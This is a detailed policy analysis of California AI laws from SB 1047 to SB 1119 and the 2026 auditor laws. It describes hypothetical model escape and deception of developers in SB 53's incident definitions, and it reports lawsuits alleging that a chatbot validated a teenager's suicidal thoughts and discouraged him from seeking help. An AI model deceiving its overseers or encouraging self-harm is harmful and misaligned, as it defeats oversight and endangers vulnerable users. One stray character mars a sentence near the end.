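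Wiener turned SB 53 into a frontier-model rule on 8 July, three weeks after the experts' report. The new version required large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for the change. A week later the Assembly's privacy committee added third-party audits despite objections from technology companies, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The audits would have started in 2030.

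The auditing requirement was still in the bill on 20 August, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). A week later, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with industry opponents and trying to persuade the governor to sign.

By 5 September, amendments had removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. The privacy committee said legislators had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns.

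The amendments were so substantial that the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee for another hearing on 11 September, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that the Assembly voted the next day and the Senate gave final approval, 29 to 8, on 13 September. Senators had backed the final version of SB 1047 by almost the same margin, so SB 53's extra support came from the Assembly. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 had enough votes in both houses to override a veto, at least on paper.

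### What the statute requires

As signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a revenue threshold of $500 million and a maximum fine of $1 million. Summaries that give a $100 million threshold or a $10 million fine describe an earlier version. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards that total. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

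Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers' reports are brief and cover details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious public danger or a breach of the law.

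Large developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they use outside assessors and manage risks from models they use internally. They must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

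The statute sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, for example, but the law does not say how many to use or what they must check. The law mainly binds developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which could tempt a cautious company to promise less.

Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so one that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing this fine.

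The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behavior), counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and damaged another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report this only if the damage reached the level of a catastrophe or the model had deceived the developer to evade controls. The deception would count only if it happened outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increased catastrophic risk.

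### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The table compares the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed with the version of SB 53 that he signed.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs, plus some fine-tuned models | More than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | No cost threshold, but a new revenue threshold |
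| Updating the scope | A state agency changes the computing thresholds with a board's approval | The Department of Technology advises the legislature | Weakened |
| Safety plan | Written before training, with a redacted version published and the full one open to the attorney general | Published framework, with redactions explained | Kept in weaker form |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Developers describe and follow their own measures | Weakened |
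| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down fully | No such duty | Dropped |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No such ban | Dropped |
| Reports at release | Compliance statement to the attorney general within 30 days | Public transparency report | More public, but less detailed |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No audit | Dropped |
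| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Mostly weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Narrowed |
| Computing clusters | Operators check large customers | No such duty | Dropped |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation for a first harmful or dangerous violation, then 30%, as well as damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
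| CalCompute | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded | Kept |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped most of its power to stop a developer from doing something dangerous. The largest cut was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a company that judged its own model dangerous could still release it if the release was consistent with its framework and its statements about the risk were honest.

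The penalties also differ greatly. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum for a first violation that caused harm would have exceeded $10 million, over ten times the maximum in SB 53. However, SB 1047's percentage penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat, while a large developer can owe a fine under SB 53 for failing to publish a required document.

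SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in a few places. It requires a public report for each new frontier model, and it drops the cost threshold, so a model trained with enough computation remains covered when computing becomes cheaper. These gains are useful but do not make up for losing the release ban and the audits.

### Did the harm laws weaken the frontier law?

The timing of the cuts gives little reason to blame the 2024 harm laws for SB 53 being weaker than the vetoed bill, although a mild version of substitution would predict a weaker law. SB 53 omitted the shutdown duty, the release ban and the checks on computing clusters from the beginning. Wiener had just lost a bill that contained them, and he was writing for the same governor. The audits and the larger fine came out after he negotiated with the industry in August 2025, almost a year after Newsom signed the harm laws.

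If those laws had reduced the pressure for a strong bill, we would expect opponents to have pointed to them. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the technology trade group TechNet argued in a joint letter that existing law on whistleblowers was already good enough. They cited the state's labor code and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud. They mention no law on deepfakes or elections in the passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces.

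The committee's analysis names none of the 2024 harm laws either. But it cites deepfakes as evidence for regulating frontier models. It lists deepfake pornography and cloned voices beside biological and chemical attacks as malicious uses of general-purpose AI, and notes that people have already used deepfakes to try to influence elections. A present harm thus helped make the case for a frontier-model rule, which fits Tokson and colleagues' view that the two concerns reinforce each other. The argument relied on the harm rather than the laws against it, though, so legislators could have made it even if Newsom had never signed a deepfake law.

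An indirect effect is harder to rule out. If the harm laws made it easier for Newsom to veto SB 1047, they also contributed to the concessions Wiener made to avoid another veto. But Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 1047 anyway, so this effect is likely small.

### Looking for a debt to the 2024 laws

SB 53 and AB 2885 share a definition of AI that was already in SB 1047. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, before Newsom signed AB 2885, so Wiener could have copied the definition from his own earlier bill.

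SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents to the attorney general. SB 53 sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, possibly because SB 896 had already given that office AI duties. If so, SB 896, the law closest in subject to SB 1047, influenced this choice, and the deepfake laws contributed nothing to it. Legislators may also have chosen the office simply because it handles emergencies.

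SB 53's official digest mentions one AI law from 2024, AB 2013, as an example of how California already regulates AI. AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data. Because it is a transparency law for developers, it resembles SB 53 more than it resembles a ban on deepfakes.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 2885, also chaired the committee that added audits to SB 53 and presented SB 53 on the Assembly floor. Her role shows that experience with AI bills carried over from one session to the next. But AB 2885 is not a harm law, and SB 53's author had already taken up frontier models in SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024, seven months before Newsom signed that year's deepfake laws.

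SB 53 therefore refutes the strong form of substitution, in which harm laws end the demand for frontier-model rules. California passed this frontier-model law the next year, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws from the same round. SB 53 cannot show that the harm laws created the demand, because the demand existed before them.

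### Who supported the two bills

Committee analyses list the organizations for and against each bill, so readers can check whether supporters lost interest after 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* lists 39 supporters. The committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 lists 54, counting three entries for the youth-led advocacy group Encode as one. Only about ten organizations appear on both lists.

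The groups that supported both bills include Encode, the service workers' union SEIU California, the progressive group Indivisible, and the AI safety organizations Redwood Research and Apart Research. Oakland Privacy, which had wanted amendments to SB 1047, supported SB 53 outright. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors effectively returned, since Encode sponsored both bills and Economic Security California Action replaced Economic Security Project Action. The third sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is not on the 2025 list. Most of the other supporters missing from that list are startups, investors, and student or research groups. None of them would obviously benefit from a deepfake law, so their absence is weak evidence about whether such laws reduce support for frontier-model rules.

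At least ten organizations concerned with children, parents or young people joined, including Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Children's Advocacy Institute and ParentsTogether Action. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the University of California, which stood to host CalCompute, also joined. The children's groups are the most relevant to the momentum hypothesis, because their joining suggests that people who care about present harms will also work for frontier-model rules.

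However, the lists exaggerate the change. The SB 1047 list predates the August 2024 amendments and omits later supporters, including ParentsTogether Action, which wrote to Newsom that September. Newsom had not yet decided on the 2025 chatbot bills when the children's groups joined, so they cannot have joined because they had just won a chatbot law. Their support shows that the two causes were compatible, but not that a victory on one leads to work on the other.

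SAG-AFTRA is the best candidate for a group that won its own law and then lost interest. Neither it nor NAVA, the voice actors' association, appears on the list of SB 53's supporters dated 11 September 2025, which is what substitution predicts. But SAG-AFTRA was also absent from the committee's list in 2024 because it joined that campaign late, and the 2025 list would have missed a similarly late endorsement.

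### The industry's position

The opposition to SB 53 was smaller and milder. The committee had listed 19 organizations as opposed to SB 1047 and two as opposed unless amended. For SB 53, it listed five as opposed and four as opposed unless amended. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the Insights Association all moved from outright opposition to opposition unless amended. The software association BSA moved from opposition unless amended to outright opposition. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments, so the final opposition may have been weaker still.

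Chamber of Progress opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, it accused the legislature of "passing laws based on science fiction fantasies". In 2025, the other trade associations instead said that SB 53 should cover risky models regardless of the size of the company that built them. They also asked for more protection for trade secrets, more flexible deadlines and 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. In 2024, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had objected that SB 1047 regulated AI technology instead of its high-risk uses. A year later, its members conceded much of that objection by asking for a framework that covered the risks of all frontier models.

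Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its letter to legislators, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It said it and other leading developers already followed most of the practices in the bill, but that without a law, competition could tempt them to cut back.

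The committee's list for SB 53 names neither OpenAI nor Meta as a supporter or opponent, although Meta is a member of TechNet. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), OpenAI said it preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state laws". SB 53 partly meets that objection by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, which developers can then follow instead.

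The simplest reading is that the industry objected less because the bill required less, and much of what it required was already common practice. Anthropic credits voluntary safety frameworks in its letter, and the trade associations credit the amendments. The shift could also be a sign that companies had become used to regulation, as the momentum hypothesis predicts, but nobody mentions experience with the deepfake or election laws.

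### Why Newsom signed

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) gives the experts' report as the main basis for the law and calls it "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". He does not mention deepfakes, elections or any harm laws, although he had referred to such laws twice to help explain his veto of SB 1047.

The report's publication explains the timing of SB 53 well, since Wiener added the frontier provisions three weeks later. The statute also includes praise for the group's principles, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) finds that the law adopts key elements of the report. The report came out of the fight over SB 1047, an earlier frontier bill, so the path to SB 53 did not require a deepfake law.

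But the report does not explain everything Newsom accepted. The law leaves out independent audits, although the experts had emphasized outside evaluation. It also sets a revenue threshold, although they had warned against such thresholds. The threshold is especially awkward for Newsom because he had vetoed SB 1047 on the ground that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, then signed a law that reserves its main duties for the richest developers. The trade associations pointed out the problem before the final vote, quoting his own experts.

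The legislature made some effort in SB 53 to answer the old objection. It acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation, and the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. Still, if coverage had been Newsom's main concern in 2024, SB 53 should have troubled him almost as much as SB 1047 did. His decision to sign it suggests he cared more about what SB 1047 would have required of developers, which favors the explanation that he was waiting for a bill the industry could accept.

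The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also cites the federal government's failure to enact a comprehensive AI policy. That failure was a reason for California to act, but it does not explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, because Congress had been just as inactive at the time of the veto. Wiener had predicted then that a federal law would be "an uphill fight". But in January 2025 the new president, Donald Trump, revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which may have made a state law look more necessary.

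The softer bill and the experts' report together probably explain most of Newsom's decision to sign SB 53. The amendments made the bill easier to sign, and the report let him present his decision as the result of the process he had promised rather than as a retreat from his veto.

### SB 53 in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but most official evidence about how it works is not due until 2027. From 1 January that year, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both annual reports will contain only anonymized totals. The underlying incident and whistleblower reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the summaries of risks from internal use.

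In the meantime, outsiders can check from published documents whether a large developer has a framework and whether a new model came with a transparency report. They will find it much harder to tell whether the company followed its framework, and with the audits gone, the law does not require an independent check. Employees may be the best source of such evidence, but the whistleblower protections cover only those who work on critical safety risks, not the outside contractors who often test models.

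The Department of Technology's first recommendations on which models and developers the law should cover are also due by 1 January 2027. They would take effect only if the legislature passed another bill and the governor signed it.

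## Chatbots and children: SB 243, the veto of AB 1064 and Adam's Law

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, the milder of two bills about children and companion chatbots, and vetoed the stricter one, AB 1064. If signing one AI law gives him political cover to reject another, the effect should be easier to see here than in his 2024 decisions. A law against fake nude images could not substitute for SB 1047, but SB 243 covered many of the same products, the same users and some of the same dangers as AB 1064.

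Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths motivated both bills. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis of AB 1064 that reprints the veto message, describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help. Another case concerns a 14-year-old in Florida who died after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot character.

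### What the two bills required

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, mostly regulates what chatbot operators tell users and how they respond when a user is in crisis. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

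As signed, the law added three duties towards users whom the operator knew to be minors: to tell them they were talking to AI, to remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and sexual encouragement. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

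AB 1064, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior. This included encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use, disordered eating or crime, offering therapy without professional supervision, and engaging in erotic conversation. It also included prioritizing validation of a child's beliefs or desires over accuracy or safety, and optimizing for engagement at the expense of the other safeguards. From 2027, operators would have had to treat every user as a child unless they had reasonably determined otherwise.

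Suppose a company has a good crisis protocol and sends break reminders, but its chatbot can still be led into encouraging a teenager's eating disorder. The company would comply with SB 243, but AB 1064 would have barred it from offering the chatbot to teenagers.

AB 1064 and SB 1047's release ban would both have made a product's availability depend on what it might do. Newsom vetoed both bills. SB 53 and SB 243, which he signed in 2025, rely mainly on disclosure and procedures.

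### How lobbyists turned two bills into a choice

*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both. But Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, and another advocacy group, the Tech Oversight Project, withdrew their support for SB 243 just before its final passage, arguing that negotiations had weakened it. One group objected to new exemptions for video games and smart speakers and to later deadlines.

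The bill's earlier versions support their complaint. SB 243 once required regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary of the results. It also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to spend more time chatting. The amendments that delayed the annual reports until July 2027 removed both provisions. Newsom's office had consulted on the latest amendments, according to two people briefed on the matter.

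As SB 243 lost some of its original supporters, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress came to support it as an alternative to AB 1064. TechNet and the American Innovators Network continued to oppose both bills. The shift is direct evidence of substitution, at least as a lobbying strategy. Opponents of SB 1047 had no such alternative, because no milder bill on catastrophic risk required anything of developers.

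A coalition led by CCIA argued that AB 1064 would cover far more than companion chatbots and force companies to bar minors from general-purpose AI. It said no company could guarantee compliance, because the same advice on weight loss might help one child and encourage another's eating disorder. It also asked whether a chatbot would have to tell a seven-year-old the truth about Santa Claus. The coalition said companies facing private lawsuits would withdraw tutoring and translation tools from California's students.

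The coalition was right that the bill covered general-purpose chatbots, but that was deliberate. A narrower definition might have excluded ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case. The objection to the "foreseeably capable" standard is more serious, because language models can produce an enormous range of replies and no developer can show that a model will never produce a harmful one. A court might have read the standard less literally, but companies could not have counted on that.

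It is harder to predict whether companies would have shut minors out. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personas, announced a ban on users under 18 later that October, after several lawsuits. The threat of liability can evidently lead a company to exclude minors even without AB 1064. But a company whose general-purpose chatbot many students use for homework would have more to lose from such a ban.

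The coalition did not persuade the legislature, which passed AB 1064 by 31 votes to 6 in the Senate and 60 to 8 in the final Assembly vote. Those margins were enough in both houses to override a veto if no members changed their votes.

### The veto message

In his message vetoing AB 1064, Newsom acknowledges "disturbing instances" of harmful chatbot conversations and a responsibility to address them. He says this is why he signed SB 243, which he had done that day, and describes its main provisions at some length. He objects that AB 1064 is so broad that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and argues that adolescents must learn to use AI safely. He promises to work with the legislature the next year on a bill that builds on SB 243.

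This is stronger evidence of political cover than the message on SB 1047. The laws Newsom mentioned in 2024 were on other subjects, but in 2025 he presented SB 243 as his response to the same harms that AB 1064 addressed. His office had also been involved in amending SB 243.

However, Newsom did not claim that SB 243 made AB 1064 unnecessary, and his promise of another bill implies that SB 243 was not enough. His stated reason for the veto, the risk of a total ban, would have applied equally if SB 243 had failed, and the industry had been pressing that argument in letters, op-eds and digital advertisements, so he would probably have vetoed AB 1064 anyway. Without SB 243, though, he would have had nothing to offer in its place when he rejected the legislature's main response to the chatbot deaths, less than two months after the Raine case made the news.

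SB 243, a weak child-safety law, made it easier to reject AB 1064, a strong child-safety bill, but this does not show that it would make a frontier-model rule easier to reject. Newsom had already signed a frontier-model rule, SB 53. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) lists SB 53 among 16 bills that protect children and make technology safer, and does not mention the veto. One could even argue that the frontier law helped shield the veto of a child-safety bill from criticism, which is the reverse of what the substitution hypothesis predicts.

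Both vetoed bills could have kept a product from its users, and both faced intense industry opposition. Child safety was by far the more popular cause, but the governor vetoed the strict child-safety bill just as he had vetoed the strict frontier bill.

Common Sense Media's response to the veto also counts against the idea that supporters stop campaigning once they win something. On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 56, which requires warning labels on social media, and AB 1043, which requires operating systems and app stores to provide age signals. Common Sense Media, a sponsor of AB 56, called the signings a very important win (*In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections*, 2025). But its chief executive, Jim Steyer, also promised to keep working until AB 1064 became law (Contra Costa News, 2025).

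### From a ballot measure to SB 1119

Common Sense Media first tried a ballot measure, which California's voters decide directly and the governor cannot veto. Early in 2026, it joined OpenAI in proposing one with comprehensive rules for chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The partnership was unexpected, since OpenAI was the defendant in the Raine case and belonged to TechNet, which had thanked Newsom for vetoing AB 1064.

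Child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations criticized the proposal and how its sponsors had drawn it up, saying the legislature was a better place for it. The sponsors halted the effort, but two bills in the legislature, SB 1119 and AB 2023, were intended to build on the proposed framework.

Padilla and Bauer-Kahan, who had written the rival bills of 2025, wrote SB 1119 together with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists a Republican, Kate Sanchez, among the other sponsors, although she had voted against AB 1064 when it first came to the Assembly floor. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, a day after signing SB 813, a law on independent AI verification.

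According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess its risks to them and document how it will reduce those risks. If a child makes a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a parent where practicable.

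By default, children can use a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, without push notifications. The default settings also prevent the chatbot from carrying memories from one conversation to the next, with some allowance for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. Most of the duties begin in July 2027.

The law also requires independent audits. Existing chatbots must have their first audit by January 2029, then another every two years and before any major change that increases the risk to children. Operators must send a summary of each audit to the attorney general and publish a shorter one. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from at least these summary requirements until 2032. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

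The table compares the three bills in their final form.

| Provision | SB 243, signed 2025 | AB 1064, vetoed 2025 | SB 1119, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's access | Allowed, with disclosures and break reminders | Prohibited if the chatbot is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Allowed, with time limits and other safeguards |
| Who counts as a child | Users the operator knows are minors | From 2027, any user the operator has not reasonably determined to be an adult | Operators determine age or protect all users as children |
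| Harmful replies | Self-harm protocol and reasonable measures against sexual content | The chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of them | Reasonable measures against a long list |
| Risk assessment | None | None | Before release or major changes |
| Independent audits | Dropped before passage | None | First by 2029, then every two years |
| Notice to parents | None | None | For credible, imminent threats of suicide or self-harm |
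| Private lawsuits | At least $1,000 per violation for an injured person | Yes | Actual damages for financial loss above $1,000 or serious emotional harm, among other harms |

### What SB 1119 regained

Much of AB 1064's list returned in the requirement that operators take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, simulating romance with a child, attempting therapy or discouraging the child from confiding in an adult. The new list also covers excessive flattery, claims to be conscious, and requests to buy things to keep the relationship going. SB 1119 restored the independent audits that were cut from SB 243 in 2025, and added risk assessments and parental notices that neither 2025 bill's final version included.

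Adam's Law did not restore AB 1064's rule against offering children a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of harming them. An operator can offer one if it has taken reasonable measures to prevent the harm. A family that sues over a harmful reply therefore has to show that the operator's precautions were inadequate. This answers Newsom's objection that AB 1064 could lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors, since a careful operator no longer has to choose between building a perfect chatbot and excluding minors.

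Under SB 1119, families can sue over breaches of duties such as crisis response, default settings and the prevention of harmful replies, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. In one respect, children have less protection than under SB 243, which let any injured person, including a child, recover at least $1,000 per violation. SB 1119 replaced that law's special duties towards known minors with new ones that carry no such minimum.

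SB 1119 was also stricter earlier in the summer. The version before the Assembly's privacy committee on 1 July required annual audits, with the full reports sent to the attorney general, and allowed punitive damages. It also required operators to notify a parent within 12 hours by default if a child with a linked account faced a substantial risk of any covered harm, including some financial and privacy harms. Lawmakers amended the bill twice in the second half of August, shortly before the final votes. SB 53 had lost its audits entirely in similar late negotiations a year earlier, while SB 1119 kept them on a slower schedule.

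These revisions had a different result from those that turned SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, into the much weaker SB 53. SB 1119 is weaker than AB 1064 on access but broader in most other respects, and it is far stricter than SB 243. Passing SB 243 in 2025 did not prevent the stricter law in 2026. It may have helped, because SB 1119 took its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, which Padilla had said would become the "bedrock for further regulation".

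Leicht feared that age gates and parental controls would use up the political energy for rules on persuasive AI. SB 243 clearly did not use it up, but his larger worry still applies to SB 1119, which relies heavily on time limits and parental controls. The bill does little for an adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot unless the operator chooses to treat every user as a child.

### Why the second bill succeeded

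The new standard probably mattered most to Newsom, but the politics had changed too. OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119, saying that the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Newsom had asked for almost exactly that combination in his veto message.

In July, a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless it was amended, and the American Innovators Network said it would burden startups disproportionately. The August amendments may have softened some of this opposition. Either way, Newsom could now sign a strict chatbot law with the support of the company whose product had prompted it.

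Public concern about children's use of technology had also grown, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). In July, schools began enforcing a law that restricts smartphones. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a lawsuit by several states over its platforms' effects on children. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* reports that Meta and YouTube had also lost a social media addiction case in Los Angeles that year. These events could have led to the stronger law even if SB 243 had never passed.

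Newsom also had a deadline, because he had promised a bill for 2026. Daily Journal's *Newsom faces final decisions on AI, social media bills* (2026) described the September signings as a major task left near the end of his tenure. A second veto would have left his successor to fulfil the promise.

Several groups that had supported SB 53 also backed SB 1119, some of them conditionally. Encode and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported the bill, though Encode asked for a stronger version. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Oakland Privacy offered support if its authors strengthened it. Winning a frontier-model law did not reduce these groups' interest in child safety. This doesn't directly test whether child-safety laws reduce pressure for frontier-model rules, because the frontier-model law came first, but it suggests that a coalition can win on one cause and keep working on the other.

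SB 53, the frontier law, may also have influenced SB 1119's design. Both laws require companies to publish a safety policy, assess risks and set up a way to report incidents, and both use $500 million in revenue to separate large companies from small ones. But these similarities could be coincidental, because published policies and incident reports are common regulatory tools and $500 million is a round number.

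### The workplace bill and Newsom's other vetoes

Newsom made similar decisions about AI at work. In 2025, he vetoed SB 7, a bill on employers' use of automated decision systems. He signed its successor, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, on 30 September 2026, the last day he could. It prohibits employers from relying solely on such systems to discipline or dismiss workers, among other things, according to the law firm WilmerHale's review on Mondaq.

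The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and Newsom signed it even though the Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, led the opposition, complaining of broad or undefined terms. His signature counts against the idea that he simply waits until the industry accepts a bill, though that idea fits SB 53 fairly well and SB 1119 in part. A union-sponsored employment law also owes little to concern about deepfakes, elections or children, so its return is hard to credit to laws on those subjects.

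Privacy law provides a fourth example. In 2024, Newsom vetoed AB 3048, which would have required browsers to offer a universal privacy setting. His October 2025 list of signed bills includes AB 566, which applies the same idea under the name "opt-out preference signal". He has therefore rejected and later signed bills on frontier models, children's chatbots, automated management and browser privacy, which have little in common except that they are all contested areas of technology regulation.

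Looking only at successful revisions makes Newsom's habit of vetoing bills and later signing revised versions look more regular than it is. MultiState and Consumer Watchdog together listed five technology bills that he vetoed in 2024, excluding those on self-driving vehicles. Only SB 1047 and AB 3048 have clear successors among the laws he signed the next year. Bills with determined sponsors were probably more likely to get a second chance. SB 7 and SB 947 fit the full veto-and-revise sequence only if Newsom also promised further work when he vetoed SB 7.

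According to WilmerHale's review, Newsom vetoed three AI and privacy bills in 2026, objecting to their breadth or feasibility even where he agreed with their aims. He faulted SB 903, on AI in psychotherapy, partly for imprecise definitions. He said the state budget did not adequately cover the cost of AB 1542, which would have banned the sale of sensitive personal information. When he vetoed SB 1047 and AB 1064, he had also endorsed their aims but rejected their methods.

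This record makes harm laws less necessary to explain what happened to the frontier bills. If Newsom often vetoes a strict technology bill and then signs a revised version, he could have vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 even if California had no deepfake laws. The same reasoning weakens the momentum hypothesis.

Signing a milder bill may give Newsom political cover to veto a stricter one, and the events of October 2025 suggest that it does. But SB 243, which he signed,与covered the same products as AB 1064, which he vetoed. When he vetoed the frontier-model bill SB 1047 in 2024, the closest equivalent to SB 243 was SB 896, which required a study of AI threats to infrastructure, rather than any of the laws on deepfakes or elections.

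## California in September 2026: auditor laws, an executive order and a children's package

Newsom acted on both child safety and frontier AI within ten days in September 2026. On 9 September he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the auditors who check AI systems. The next day he signed 13 bills to protect children from technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 September he issued Executive Order N-9-26, which sped up the auditor laws and asked for proposals for stricter rules on frontier developers. Under the substitution hypothesis, signing a large package of children's laws should have made him less likely to go further on frontier models, but he issued the order eight days later.

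The month is a less clean test than those dates suggest. Both auditor laws put duties on auditors rather than developers, so neither is a frontier-model rule. But SB 1047 would have made frontier developers hire an auditor every year, and legislators cut a similar requirement from SB 53. The new laws so prepare a profession that a future frontier-model rule could use.

Much of the children's package had little to do with AI. A review of the session on Mondaq (2026) describes AB 1709, which bars social media and similar platforms from offering addictive features such as personalized feeds to users under 16, and AB 2246, which replaces an older law on the design of online services for children. Another law lets families opt out of school-issued laptops, according to an Associated Press article in Education Week. Of the bills in these two accounts, only SB 1119 (Adam's Law) and SB 867 deal mainly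 with chatbots.

### How the auditor laws work

Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, auditors must tell the agency which laws they audit against, their certifications and their procedures. They must keep their audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

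The law also includes rules to keep auditors independent. They may not accept an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Each report must give the audit's scope, results and limitations, recommend remedies for any deficiencies, and state whether the company followed its own safety standards. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

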